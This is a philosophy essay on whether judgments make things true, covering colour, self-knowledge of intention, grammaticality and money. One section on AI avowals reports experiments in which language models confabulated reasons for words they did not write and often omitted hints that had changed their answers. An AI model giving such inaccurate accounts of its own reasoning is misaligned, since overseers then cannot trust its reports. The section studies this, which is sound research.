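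A dispositionalist can reply that a property may be a disposition without looking like one, just as water doesn't look like H2O. This reply is reasonable if the theory is only about what colours are. But Boghossian and Velleman are attacking the view that colour experience is accurate because it represents things as having these dispositions, and the reply doesn't defend that view. They conclude that colour experience is systematically mistaken, though we can still sensibly describe things by the colours they appear to have in standard conditions.

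Primitivists think colours are simple qualities that we can't identify with reflectances or dispositions. In John Campbell's version, these qualities don't depend on perceivers, so if the chip has only one exact shade, at most one of Brit and Mitt is right. Pautz (2006), in *Color Eliminativism*, argues that on this version nearly everyone would probably be wrong nearly all the time. Colour vision evolved because it helped animals with tasks such as finding food, and it could have done this whether or not the colours they saw matched the simple colours of things, so a match would be an unlikely coincidence. He thinks shape is different because seeing shapes accurately helps an animal survive, since a monkey that misjudges the shape of a branch may fall.

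McGinn later became a primitivist as well, but he held that a thing has a simple colour exactly when it is disposed to produce experiences of that colour in the relevant creatures. This makes lasting error impossible. But if Brit and Mitt are both relevant, the chip has two incompatible simple colours, and if only one of them is, McGinn has to explain why.

### Nothing is green

Eliminativists think that no object has a colour, so Brit and Mitt both misperceive the chip. To explain how people could see colours that nothing has, Pautz describes a woman who hallucinates a tomato. Her experience represents something red and round in front of her, although nothing red or round is there. According to eliminativists, when she sees a real tomato, her experience is right about the shape and wrong about the colour. The error is useful because apparent colours help people tell objects apart.

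In his 2006 paper, which he has since marked as defunct, Pautz argues for eliminativism on grounds of simplicity. If colours would have to be simple qualities, believing in them adds an extra layer of properties to the surfaces of things, and he thinks we have no good reason to do so. Physicalists can reject the argument at the start, since they don't think colours would be anything extra.

Variation alone is a weak argument for eliminativism. Brit and Mitt's disagreement about the chip is a reason to doubt that it has one exact shade, but they agree that it is green.

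### Two raters and one text

Suppose one rater gives an explanation of compound interest five out of five for clarity, and another gives it two. The possibilities are similar to those for Brit and Mitt. Clarity may be relative to the reader, so that the explanation is clear for one rater and unclear for the other. The explanation may have a single degree of clarity, which at least one of them has misjudged. Or there may be no such quality as clarity, and the scores may reflect only facts about the raters.

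The choice affects how we should interpret an average. Averaging the readings of several thermometers usually gives a better estimate of the temperature. But if Brit sees pure green at 520 nanometres and Mitt sees it at 500, a light at 510 will probably look slightly bluish to Brit and slightly yellowish to Mitt. Similarly, if clarity is relative to the reader, an average rating of three and a half may not describe how clear the explanation is to either rater.

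The comparison fails once the raters talk to each other. The one who gave the lower score can point out that the explanation never defines "principal", and the other may reread it and change her mind. Brit, however, can't give Mitt a reason that will make the chip stop looking yellowish to him. Discussion can reveal things that a rater overlooked, though persuasion doesn't prove that there was one correct score, since a rater may give way out of politeness or come to share the other's standards. When the raters have nothing left to point out, as may happen if they disagree about whether a joke in the text is funny, they are in much the same position as Brit and Mitt.

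## Does a sincere statement of intention help make itself true?

When Brit and Mitt disagree about the colour of a chip, neither has special authority. But if Brit says that she intends to go swimming tomorrow and Mitt says that she doesn't, we normally believe Brit, and it would be odd to ask her how she knows. Philosophers call a statement like hers an avowal, meaning a sincere statement about one's own present state of mind that doesn't rest on evidence.

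In *Self-knowledge*, Wright (1998) distinguishes avowals of sensations, such as "I have a headache", from avowals of attitudes, such as "I believe that term ends on the 27th". In both cases people normally have no grounds to offer, and it would be strange for them to say they don't know. If somebody understands the words "I have a headache" and says them sincerely, she has one. Attitudes are different, because people sometimes deceive themselves about what they believe or want. We should still accept what they say unless we have a reason not to.

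This authority is unusually hard to lose. If someone turns out to have poor colour vision or a bad memory, we may come to distrust everything she says about colours or the past. Wright thinks we could not distrust everything she sincerely says about her beliefs, hopes and intentions, because we would then no longer be treating her as someone who has them.

Some statements about one's own mind do rest on evidence. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma hears that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley, notices how much this upsets her, and concludes after a few minutes that Mr Knightley must marry nobody but herself. We could ask for her reasons, and she could be wrong. But she didn't need evidence to know that Harriet's news had upset her.

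### Looking inward and looking ahead

The obvious explanation is that Brit can observe her own mind, as someone looking into a kaleidoscope can report patterns that nobody else can see. Her avowals would then track her intentions.

Wright draws on Wittgenstein to argue against this. If intending to swim were an event that Brit observed on Monday, nothing she did on Tuesday could affect whether it had happened. But we do judge claims about intention by what people go on to do. An intention can also cover more situations than anyone could have in mind at once. Wright gives the example of a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses, which commits him to prosecuting in endlessly many possible cases.

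The first point is not conclusive, since later events can be evidence of earlier ones, as a rash can be evidence of last week's infection. Wright needs the stronger claim that later behaviour is part of what we are talking about when we ascribe an intention, as it is when we call somebody brave. But people need evidence to know that they are brave. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* says that intentions seem to lie between sensations and character traits. We know them as directly as our headaches, but they are tied to behaviour as courage is.

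### Wright's proposal

Wright's solution is that Brit's judgment about her intention helps to settle what she intends, rather than tracking it. Her judging that she intends to swim is part of what makes it true that she intends to, as people's admiration is part of what makes a chair fashionable. This differs from the familiar point that telling people our plans makes us more likely to carry them out. That is a causal effect, and Brit could avoid it by telling nobody.

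The provisional biconditional for intention is:

*If the C-conditions are met, then S intends to do A if and only if S judges that she intends to do A.*

The C-conditions are that S has the relevant concepts, that she is attending to the question of what she intends, and that she is not deceiving herself. The first two are substantial, but the third is not, because Wright uses "self-deception" for any motivated condition that might make someone ignorant of or mistaken about her intentions. He also wants to exclude similar conditions without a motive, such as the effects of a drug. Saying that Brit is in no such condition is therefore nearly the same as saying that she is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we can't replace the phrase with a list, because the circumstances that might lead people to deceive themselves are endless.

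Wright therefore replaces the third condition with a presumption that we are entitled to assume people are not deceiving themselves unless we have definite evidence that they are. Without the condition, the biconditional is false as a generalisation, because some people do deceive themselves. But for any one person about whom we know nothing relevant, we are justified in believing that it holds without investigating her first. Wright calls the biconditional "a priori credible", which is weaker than being knowable a priori.

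He then asks why we should have this entitlement. If intentions were entirely independent of people's judgments about them, it would seem more sensible to keep an open mind until we had checked. He answers that a person's judgments defeasibly settle what she intends, meaning that evidence of self-deception can overturn them.

There may be a rival explanation. Someone who usually had no idea what she intended could not make plans or carry them out, so perhaps we would not count her as having intentions at all. It would then be a priori that people mostly know what they intend, even though each judgment tracked an intention that was already there. If this is right, intention fails the extremal condition, as pain does.

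### When behaviour overturns an avowal

In January Daniel sincerely tells his sister that he intends to visit their estranged father before Easter. The father lives an hour's drive away, and Daniel has a car and most weekends free. His sister offers to come with him one Saturday, but he says he is busy and spends the day clearing out the garage. His father leaves a message inviting him to lunch, and he doesn't call back. In March he volunteers for a work trip that takes up the last two weekends before Easter, although a colleague was happy to go, and he seems relieved when the dates are confirmed. Throughout, he says he is going to visit.

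One missed Saturday would be weak evidence that Daniel never intended to go. He could have had the intention in January and then forgotten, changed his mind or lost his nerve. The stronger evidence is that he never takes a step towards the visit, avoids every opportunity somebody else creates, and keeps avowing the intention anyway. The best explanation may be that he never intended to go and wanted to think of himself as a son who would. Wright mentions this kind of case, in which people credit themselves with intentions that are desirable but difficult to carry out.

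We can then no longer presume that Daniel is not deceiving himself, so his judgment no longer settles what he intended. Something else must make it true that he had no such intention, and the obvious candidate is how his conduct fits together with his other attitudes. Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, reports an objection that the philosopher Alexander Miller bases on this. Miller argues that if a judgment counts only when it belongs to a picture of the person that makes sense overall, then this overall fit, not the judgment, explains why we may believe the biconditional.

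Wright can reply that fit more often rules out some intentions than singles one out. On Monday evening Brit is at home reading. Everything she has done is compatible with her intending to swim tomorrow, intending to go to the library, or having no plans. She judges that she intends to swim. Wright holds that when a judgment like this fits well enough with the rest, there is "nothing else that makes it true". That claim is too strong if some state of Brit's brain already distinguishes the three possibilities, as an opponent will suggest.

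Annalisa Coliva would describe Daniel differently, because she distinguishes commitments from dispositions to behave in certain ways. People form commitments by judging what to do, and they are responsible for them. They can also fail to live up to a commitment and still have it. On this view, Daniel's avowal was true because he had the commitment, though he also had dispositions that worked against it. This protects his authority, but his sister wanted to know whether he was really planning to come, and she can learn very little about that from his commitment.

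Hossein Khani thinks Wright need not have worried about self-deception. If someone were deceived about nearly all her attitudes, she would not be rational enough for the account to apply to her, and isolated cases like Daniel's don't threaten the general claim. But even one such case is a counterexample to a biconditional that is supposed to hold whenever the C-conditions are met, so Wright seems right to want either a condition or a presumption to deal with it.

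### Judgments already have content

Paul Boghossian raises a more basic objection. Brit's judgment that she intends to swim is itself a state of mind with a content, since it is about swimming and not sailing. If we apply Wright's account to this judgment too, what makes it true that she has it is her judging that she judges that she intends to swim. That further judgment needs another to settle it, and so on. People don't have an endless series of judgments about their own judgments, and even if they did, nothing would ever settle the content of the first.

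Wright (2012), in *Replies Part II*, accepts that this is a serious problem. He points out that it arises because the facts that do the settling are of the same kind as the facts they are supposed to settle, not merely because judgments settle only part of a concept's extension. In the case of colour, facts of another kind can settle the rest.

One reply is to stop the regress at the first step. Judgments would settle intentions, and something else, such as a person's training in a language, would settle what her judgments are about. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* notes that Boghossian's argument directly concerns only belief and gives no separate reason to extend the result to every other attitude. But Brit also knows without evidence what she believes. Wright would have to explain that authority differently, and that explanation might then cover intention too. He describes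 this option as building in an unexplained exception.

Wright also considers a view he finds in Wittgenstein, which he calls the Default View. On this view, a person's avowals stand unless we can make better sense of her by overriding them, and this is a basic rule of how we talk about minds that nothing deeper explains. The view avoids the regress because it doesn't say what intentions consist in. But Wright finds it disappointing, since accepting it would mean treating something as basic just because we have failed to explain it.

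### Leaving it to an interpreter

Wright's preferred solution in 2012 moves the judgment to another person. He starts from Donald Davidson's proposal that the facts about someone's mind do not go beyond what an ideal interpreter with all the relevant information would conclude. Wright adds that a good interpreter must respect what the person says about herself as far as possible and avoid ascribing attitudes that she doesn't acknowledge. Avowals therefore keep their authority, but the interpreter can overrule Daniel's because it fits poorly with everything else he does. The interpretation as a whole settles what Daniel intends, so no single judgment of his has to.

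The regress may simply have moved. In a footnote Wright asks whether he has merely replaced dependence on the person's own attitudes with dependence on the interpreter's. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, makes the same point about Davidson and Daniel Dennett. He formulates their view as the claim that the following is a priori:

*x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.*

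To attribute a belief to someone is to have a belief about her, so the right-hand side of the biconditional presupposes facts of the kind that the left-hand side is about. Byrne concludes that we can't use the biconditional to explain what such facts consist in, though it might still be true. Yates considers this circularity deeper than the one in the equation for goodness, where the judgment and the fact differ in kind.

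Byrne also doubts that the biconditional is true. Suppose a man walking alone in a forest sees a rabbit, briefly believes there is a rabbit ahead, shows no sign of the belief and forgets it at once. An interpreter who knew only his actual behaviour would have no reason to ascribe the belief, yet he had it. Or suppose somebody believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing her. If an interpreter began to observe her, she might lose that belief, just as the chameleon loses its colour when the light comes on. The first-person account works better for the rabbit case, because the man could have said what he believed if somebody had asked him at the time.

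In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry (2021) tries to show that what someone believes can depend on an interpreter without depending on the interpreter's judgments. In his example, George pretends to be a vegetarian on moral grounds to impress his boss, Nadia, and she judges that he believes eating meat is wrong. But her model of someone with that belief includes avoiding meat in private, which George doesn't do. Curry thinks that what George believes depends on whether he fits Nadia's model, not on whether she judges that he does. This explains how interpreters can be wrong. It is less clear that it answers the charge of circularity, since having such a model also seems to be a state of mind, and we can ask what makes it true that Nadia has that model and not another.

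### The C-conditions for an AI system

Conversational AI systems also produce sentences such as "I intend to run the tests before I submit this code". We can go through Wright's conditions one by one to see whether such a sentence could have the same standing as Brit's avowal.

The system would first need the concept of intention. Current language models can explain the difference between intending, hoping and predicting, and can apply it to characters in a story. These abilities are much of the evidence we use to judge that a person has the concept. Someone who thinks that having the concept requires having intentions of one's own will want further evidence.

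Attention is harder to establish. A person who attends to what she intends does more than recall what people usually say when asked. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human avowals, so it could produce a plausible one that doesn't depend on its own state. Developers also train models on how to describe themselves. We therefore can't assume that the model's sentence expresses a judgment, and Wright's account is about judgments, not the sincere statements that express them.

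The presumption against self-deception raises the greatest difficulty. Wright thinks we can't doubt all of a person's avowals and still treat her as having attitudes, but we can do this with machines. Dennett observed that people naturally say a chess computer thinks it ought to get its queen out early. They say this because of how it plays, and the computer makes no avowals. We could likewise ascribe goals to a language model based on what it does, while ignoring everything it says about its goals. So it seems that we would have to check its reports before we could justifiably trust them.

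### Checking the reports

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether models can report on internal states that an experimenter has induced. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a particular word, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model beforehand that this might happen, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

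Another of Lindsey's experiments concerned intention more directly. The experimenter wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it.

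In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami and colleagues (2025) repeated the first experiment with a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also got a success rate of about 20%. But performance fell sharply when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model could sort injections into four levels of strength with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that it detected something about its own state but couldn't reliably say what it was.

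In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may perform differently.

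### Accuracy and authority

These experiments measure accuracy. In each, the researchers knew the right answer independently of the model's report, because they had injected the concept, written the word or planted the hint. If a future model scored 100%, its reports would track its states and we would have excellent reason to believe them, but that reason would come from experience, as it does with a well-tested thermometer.

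Authority is a separate matter, and it doesn't require perfect accuracy, since people keep theirs despite cases like Daniel's. Poor results about hints don't show that a model lacks authority either, because even people can't simply avow what caused an answer, and a person might also fail to notice that a hint had influenced her. The "bread" experiment is more relevant. The model said that it had meant to use the word, and we have no inclination to think that its saying so made this true, because we know that the experimenter wrote the word.

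A stated plan is a better candidate. Suppose a model writes that it will run the tests before submitting its code, and nothing had already settled whether it would. The sentence stays in the text the model works from, so it may well lead the model to run the tests. But this is the causal kind of self-fulfilment, as when Brit tells her friends she is going swimming.

Imagine two copies of a model that behave identically in every task, except that their developers have trained one to say that it has no goals and the other to say that it wants to help people. If these reports had authority, we should presume that the two copies differ in their goals. Most of us would probably conclude that they differ only in what they say about themselves. We would be slower to conclude this about two people reading at home on Monday evening, one of whom said that she intended to go swimming the next day.

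## Do speakers' judgments make a sentence grammatical?

Native speakers of English reject "Herself loves Mary" at once. Few can say which rule it breaks, but they don't need evidence about how other people talk, just as Brit could say what she intended without having to find out. Since there would be no English without English speakers, one might conclude that their judgments help make a sentence grammatical.

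Most linguists would first distinguish acceptability from grammaticality, as Noam Chomsky did in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). A sentence is acceptable to the extent that it sounds good to speakers, and it is grammatical if the rules of the grammar permit it. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) describe grammaticality as only one of several factors that affect acceptability. They add that speakers have no conscious access to the grammar in their minds. Strictly, then, so-called "grammaticality judgments" are only reports of how a sentence sounds to speakers.

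### Two sentences that separate the properties

"The letter the lawyer wrote arrived" is an ordinary sentence with a clause, "the lawyer wrote", in the middle. If we add a clause about the lawyer in the same way, we get "The letter the lawyer the widow hired wrote arrived." Most people find this impossible to follow. But it follows the same rule twice, and we can work out on paper what it means: the widow hired the lawyer, the lawyer wrote the letter, and the letter arrived. Chomsky's explanation is that the grammar permits such sentences but they overload memory, since the listener has to keep track of three nouns before reaching a verb.

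The grammar does not seem to forbid a second clause inside the first, since "The letter the lawyer I hired wrote arrived" has the same structure and is noticeably easier to understand.

The opposite case is "More people have been to Russia than I have." In *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*, Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues (2018) write that native speakers report that sentences like this are acceptable and meaningful, but judge them incoherent when they think more carefully. "More people" needs two numbers of people to compare, as in "More people have been to Russia than to Berlin", and "than I have" doesn't supply the second. *Comparative illusions are evidence of rational inference in language comprehension* suggests that listeners replace the sentence with a similar one that makes sense, perhaps "People have been to Russia more than I have."

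It is less certain that the Russia sentence is ungrammatical. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but breaks no rule of grammar. If the fault in the Russia sentence lies only in its meaning, people are right at first about its grammar but wrong to think it makes sense. Either way, their confidence in their first impression is misplaced.

### Evidence about the speaker's mind

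For Chomsky, a language is a system in an individual speaker's mind, and linguistics is a branch of psychology. Speakers' judgments are evidence about this system, as a patient's reports are evidence about an illness.

Smith (2006) defends this view in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language* by arguing that a sentence's structure is not in its sound. "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" differ by one word, but in the first somebody else pleases John and in the second John does the pleasing. The sounds don't mark this difference, so the listener's mind must supply it.

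Smith asks what a speaker could be right or wrong about when she claims to know her language, if a system in her own mind determines what that language is. He answers by distinguishing this system, which works unconsciously, from her conscious judgments. The system fixes which strings of words are grammatical for her, and her judgments count as knowledge when they track it. He calls speakers "generally authoritative (though not infallible)" about their own grammar. On this view, grammaticality depends on the speaker's mind but not on her judgments.

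### Opinions about something outside the mind

Michael Devitt rejected this picture in *Ignorance of Language* (2006). He thinks linguists study the sentences people speak and write, not the competence (the underlying ability) that produces them. In *Linguistic Luck* (Devitt 2023), he says these sentences are typically governed, to some extent, by the rules of a language the community shares.

Devitt (2014), in *Linguistic Intuitions*, compares a speaker's judgment to that of a palaeontologist who sees a bit of white stone in grey rock and immediately says "a pig's jawbone". Her judgment is quick because she has years of experience, and "theory-laden" because she could not make it without certain background beliefs and training. Similarly, a speaker's competence lets her try to say or understand a string of words, but she has to form her own opinion about what happens when she tries. Devitt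 uses a version of the Russia sentence, about France, to show that these opinions can be wrong.

He also points to evidence that children learn to speak their language in early childhood but learn to make judgments about it only in middle childhood. Robert Matthews's fieldwork on Catalan in the Pyrenees provides further evidence. Many of the villagers he questioned were illiterate. They spoke the language perfectly well, but he had trouble getting even the plurals of some nouns from them, while people with a little schooling were good informants. If competence alone produced speakers' judgments, schooling should not have made so much difference. Miščević (2018), in *Intuitions*, replies that the villagers may not have understood what Matthews was asking. He suspects they would have ridiculed a neighbour who spoke defectively, which suggests they could tell when something was wrong.

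Miščević also asks how general intelligence could work out what is wrong with "Herself loves Mary". The explanation involves the position of "herself" in the sentence's structure, and most people know nothing about such structure. He concludes that the speaker's competence must at least signal that there is a problem, and that this signal is the core of the judgment. Devitt allows that a speaker may notice she has trouble with a string and then diagnose the trouble. So their views on where judgments come from are closer than they seem, though they still disagree about what the judgments are about.

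Devitt compares sentences to horseshoes, which we can study without knowing anything about the blacksmith. Smith objects that we can't recognise a sentence without the relevant competence, since someone who knows no Russian can't distinguish Russian from noises that sound like it. This is true, but recognising a fossil also takes training, and the fossil existed before anyone had that training. Smith's better argument is that grammatical structure must consist in a relation between sounds and something else, and that the only plausible candidate is the speaker's mind. Devitt can accept much of this, because he agrees that minds may largely determine the properties of sentences. He denies only that this makes linguistics a study of minds, just as economics isn't part of physics even if physical facts ultimately determine everything.

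### Correctness as a social norm

In *Concerning the Synthesis between Intuition-based Study of Norms and Observation-based Study*, Itkonen (2005) takes a third view, that a language is a social institution made up of norms. He argues that we can't discover these norms just by observing what people say, because people utter some incorrect sentences and never utter most of the correct ones. Speakers know by intuition what is correct in clear cases, but we need observation for less clear ones, such as forms that vary between regions or are changing.

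One version of this view is that correctness consists in the community's settled acceptance. Miščević defends something close to it. He holds that the order of determination runs partly from speakers' judgments to correctness, so a string of sounds is a correct sentence partly *because* a competent speaker would recognise it as one. He gives the example of a Croatian sentence written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The two inscriptions look quite different, but he thinks they are the same sentence because a reader who knew both scripts would take them to be. On his full account, a string has its linguistic properties if and only if normal speakers would accept it and would produce it if suitably prompted.

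In *Grammaticality, response-dependence and the ontology of linguistic objects*, Haukioja (2000) reaches the related conclusion that grammaticality is both objective and tied to the responses of competent speakers. Haukioja bases this on a theory like Pettit's of how people learn concepts from examples.

### Running the test

Wright's provisional biconditional for grammaticality would be:

*If the C-conditions are met, then a string of words is grammatical in S's language if and only if S judges that it is grammatical.*

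The C-conditions might be that S is a native speaker, is sober and attentive, knows the question is about grammar and not about truth or politeness, and has time to think again. The last condition deals with the Russia sentence, assuming it is ungrammatical. People correct their first judgment with a more careful one, much as they settle a dispute about colour by looking again in better light.

The widow's letter is a harder case. An attentive native speaker with a normal memory may go on rejecting the sentence however long she thinks about it. If we required her to have enough memory to handle every grammatical sentence, the C-conditions would presuppose which sentences are grammatical, and independence would fail. If we gave her a pencil instead, she would be working out whether the sentence follows the rules, and we would trust the result over how the sentence sounds, just as we trust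 a ruler over how a floor tile looks. A defender of the biconditional could accept that the sentence is ungrammatical, but would then have to explain why the version with "I" is better.

The three views give different verdicts on the biconditional:

- **Chomsky's view:** The biconditional is false, because limits on memory can make a speaker reject what her grammar permits. Even where her judgments match her grammar, the best explanation is that the system in her mind guides them, so the extremal condition fails.
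- **Devitt's view:** Speakers are reliable about simple sentences, but we know this from experience, as we know that palaeontologists are reliable about bones. The a priority condition therefore fails.
- **The community view:** The biconditional holds for clear cases if we replace S with competent speakers in general. It is hard to conceive of a sentence that all of them accept for generations, even after reflection, and that is still bad English. A teacher who insists that nobody may end a sentence with a preposition seems to be wrong about English. An individual speaker's judgment still only tracks the norm, as a chess player's judgment about how bishops move tracks the rules of chess.

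The community view is the most favourable to judgment-dependence, but the Catalan villagers raise a difficulty for it. They rarely made judgments about grammar, yet their plurals could be correct or incorrect. So the way people speak and understand one another may fix the norms, rather than their opinions about what is grammatical. Grammaticality would then depend on speakers without being judgment-dependent. Usage and opinion can also conflict. The linguist William Labov found that some people condemn forms they use themselves. Miščević's account requires both production and acceptance, so it seems to imply that a form is incorrect if everyone uses it but disapproves of it. Many people would say that such a form is part of the language.

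### Do linguists and other speakers agree?

Linguists have traditionally relied on their own judgments and those of a few colleagues. Critics worry that linguists' theories influence what sounds right to them. To find out how often other speakers agree, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida took a random sample of sentences that authors had marked as unacceptable in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. They paired each with a similar sentence that was supposed to be better. They ended up with 149 pairs and used eight versions of each sentence.

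They recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks. One group scored sentences relative to a reference sentence, another rated them from 1 to 7, and the third chose the better sentence in each pair. Agreement with the linguists ranged from 85% to 99%, depending on the task and the statistical analysis. Their preferred figure, 95% with a margin of error of just over five percentage points, comes from the choice task. Participants in that task significantly favoured the sentence the linguists preferred in 141 of the 149 pairs, and the other sentence in four. Mahowald and colleagues (2016), whose study is listed in FORRT's database as a successful replication, found that the differences within pairs ranged continuously from very large to small or nonexistent.

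These results make it unlikely that linguists' theories often reverse their judgments about English sentences of this sort. But as Sprouse and colleagues point out, when the two methods agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. A survey of first impressions would probably find that linguists and everyone else like the Russia sentence and dislike the one about the widow's letter. The study also compared sentences in pairs, and one sentence can sound better than another even when both are grammatical or neither is.

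The agreement also does not favour any of the three views. Chomsky would expect speakers of English to agree because they have similar systems in their minds, Devitt because they are experienced observers of the same language, and Itkonen because they know the same norms.

### Scoring language models

Researchers also use human judgments to test language models, most obviously by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to sentences that people find acceptable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews such work. In a 2017 experiment, Lau and colleagues collected ratings for well-formed sentences and for sentences made awkward by machine translation into another language and back. Their best model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, and reaching that figure required adjusting the raw probabilities.

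Probability is a poor guide to grammar, because a grammatical sentence can be very unlikely. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained the probe without human judgments and tested it on sentences that people had judged. It separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones better than probability did.

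A probe trained to detect grammaticality might be detecting acceptability instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes trained on grammatical contrasts also responded to other things that affect acceptability, such as how plausible a sentence is or how easy it is to imagine. They did, but they responded more strongly to grammaticality.

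Human scores stand for different things in different studies. Lau and colleagues were trying to predict the ratings themselves, so a model that scored the sentence about the widow's letter as low as people do would be succeeding. When researchers use human judgments to test for grammaticality, they treat those judgments as the ground truth about a property distinct from the ratings. On Chomsky's view or Devitt's, a probe that classified the sentence as grammatical might be right and the human label wrong. On the community view, a settled judgment could not be wrong in this way, but the average of many quick ratings may not be a settled judgment.

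The 2026 review reports that people's ratings of good and bad sentences differ less when the sentences are placed in a text. The surrounding text presumably doesn't change which sentences English grammar permits, so the ratings must at least partly reflect something other than grammaticality.

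## How does collective acceptance make something correct?

On the community view of grammar, speakers together settle what is correct, though any one of them can still get it wrong. Money seems to work in a similar way. A twenty-dollar bill is printed paper that weighs about a gram. The philosopher John Searle calls its weight a brute fact, because the paper would weigh the same if there were no human institutions. He calls the fact that it is money an institutional fact.

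Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, debate Searle's 1995 book of the same name. In one of the book's examples, a tribe builds a wall around its territory, and the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. It slowly crumbles until only a line of stones remains. Anyone could step over the stones, and they keep people out only because the tribe and its neighbours still accept that they mark the boundary. Searle says the stones have a status function, which is a function that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

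Searle's formula for facts that depend on collective acceptance is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, bills that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). He calls such rules constitutive because what they govern doesn't exist without them. Nobody could play chess before it had rules, for instance, though people ate before they had table manners.

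Saying that a bill is money because people accept it as money need not be circular. Frank Hindriks, in *The Social Ontology of Money*, distinguishes between a rule that identifies the bills, for instance by their paper and printing, and a rule about what their holders may do, such as buy things and pay debts. To accept a bill as money is to accept that its holder may use it in these ways, and we could explain these uses to somebody who had never heard of money.

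The formula fits bank balances less well. Barry Smith objected that a computer record only represents money, so there is no X that counts as money. Searle accepted this and describes the formula as a mnemonic, not a definition.

### What people accept and what they would accept

The basic equation is about what a subject *would* judge. Hindriks (2006) argues in *Acceptance-dependence* that concepts like money depend instead on what a group actually accepts.

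Suppose that the people of two islands have the same eyesight, needs and temperament. The eastern islanders use cowrie shells as money. Nobody on the western island has thought of doing this, though everyone there would agree at once if somebody suggested it. Cowries look white in good light to people on both islands, so on a response-dependent theory of colour they are white on both. But they are money only on the eastern island, because the western islanders, though ready to accept them as money, have not yet done so.

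Hindriks calls a concept F acceptance-dependent if we can know a priori that it satisfies this condition, or a close variant of it:

*x is F in context C if and only if the relevant group in C accepts x as F.*

In one variant, an authority declares that x is F, as a central bank may do for a new banknote. In another, the group accepts a general rule, or an authority declares one, and x is F according to that rule. Popularity also depends on people's actual responses, but in a different way. A government can make something money by declaring that it is, but it can't make a song popular that way, because people have to like the song.

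Hindriks also applies his account to constitutional law. Johnston had suggested that a US law is constitutional if the Supreme Court is not disposed, in the end, to regard it as unconstitutional. Hindriks replies that where the constitution is clear, the justices' dispositions ought to track whether the law conflicts with it. But the justices have a real choice where the constitution is unclear, for instance about what "liberty" covers. There may then be no fact about how they would rule, so only their actual ruling can settle the question. The constitution has its status because people accept it as the constitution.

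Hindriks concludes that concepts such as "money" are less objective than "red". If the eastern islanders stop accepting cowries, cowries will immediately stop being money, and a persuasive speaker could bring this about. If the islanders' eyes changed, however, he would say that they had acquired different colour concepts and that the cowries had stayed the same colour. This contrast is doubtful, because on an unrigidified equation for colour, the cowries would change colour too.

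Hindriks's argument from error is better. A whole community of normal people could be wrong about a colour if the light was bad. But he thinks a whole community can't be wrong about what its money is, provided its members are right about one another's beliefs. Individuals can still be wrong, like a trader who thinks the eastern islanders also accept glass beads.

### The forged banknote

Suppose a forger makes a twenty-dollar bill so well that nobody ever detects it. Shopkeepers and bank clerks accept it for years, until it burns in a house fire. Everyone who handles the bill mistakenly believes it is genuine, though they are right that the others believe this too.

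In Smith and Searle's exchange, Smith uses a similar case against the formula. A forger floods Albania with fake dollars, which count as dollars there but are not dollars. Searle replies that a bill is genuine if it meets the criteria people accept for counting something as a dollar, and that these criteria prevail over what people mistakenly count as one.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, states the point more exactly. Slightly simplified, her principle for an institutional kind K, such as money, is this:

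*x is K if and only if there are conditions such that people collectively accept that anything meeting them is K, and x meets them.*

Collective acceptance sets the conditions a bill must meet to be genuine. Whether a particular bill meets them depends on where it was printed, which acceptance can't change. So a clerk who judges that a bill is genuine is tracking whether it meets those conditions.

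A bill can also be genuine without anyone judging that it is. Searle imagines one that drops from the printing press through a crack in the floorboards, where nobody ever sees it. It is still money, because it meets the conditions.

Hindriks can deal with both bills by using the variant of his condition that mentions a general rule, but then his claim that a community can't be mistaken holds for the rule, not for every application of it. Thomasson argues more carefully that a community can't be wrong about the conditions it accepts as *sufficient* for being money. It can be wrong about much else, including why the rule holds. For example, people may believe that God made someone their king when their own acceptance did.

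People would reject the forged bill if they found out about it, which is one sign that their standard concerns where a bill comes from and not just how it looks. If they found out and decided to go on accepting such bills, they would have changed the standard. What people would do matters even for money, because it shows which rule they actually accept, so the contrast between actual and imagined responses is less sharp than the example of the islands suggests.

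### A recession that nobody has noticed

Other social facts don't depend on people accepting anything about them. A kingdom where trade shrinks for two years and many people lose their jobs is in a recession, even if nobody there has the concept of a recession. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, takes this point from Thomasson, who also points out that people could be racist before anyone had the concept of racism.

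Recessions depend on what people do and think, since they consist partly in people buying and hiring less. But they depend only causally on what people think about recessions. Widespread fear of a recession, for example, may help cause one by making people spend less. When economists judge that a country is in recession, they are tracking a fact that their judgment does not create. Searle came to accept that there are such facts, though he regards them as consequences of institutions such as money.

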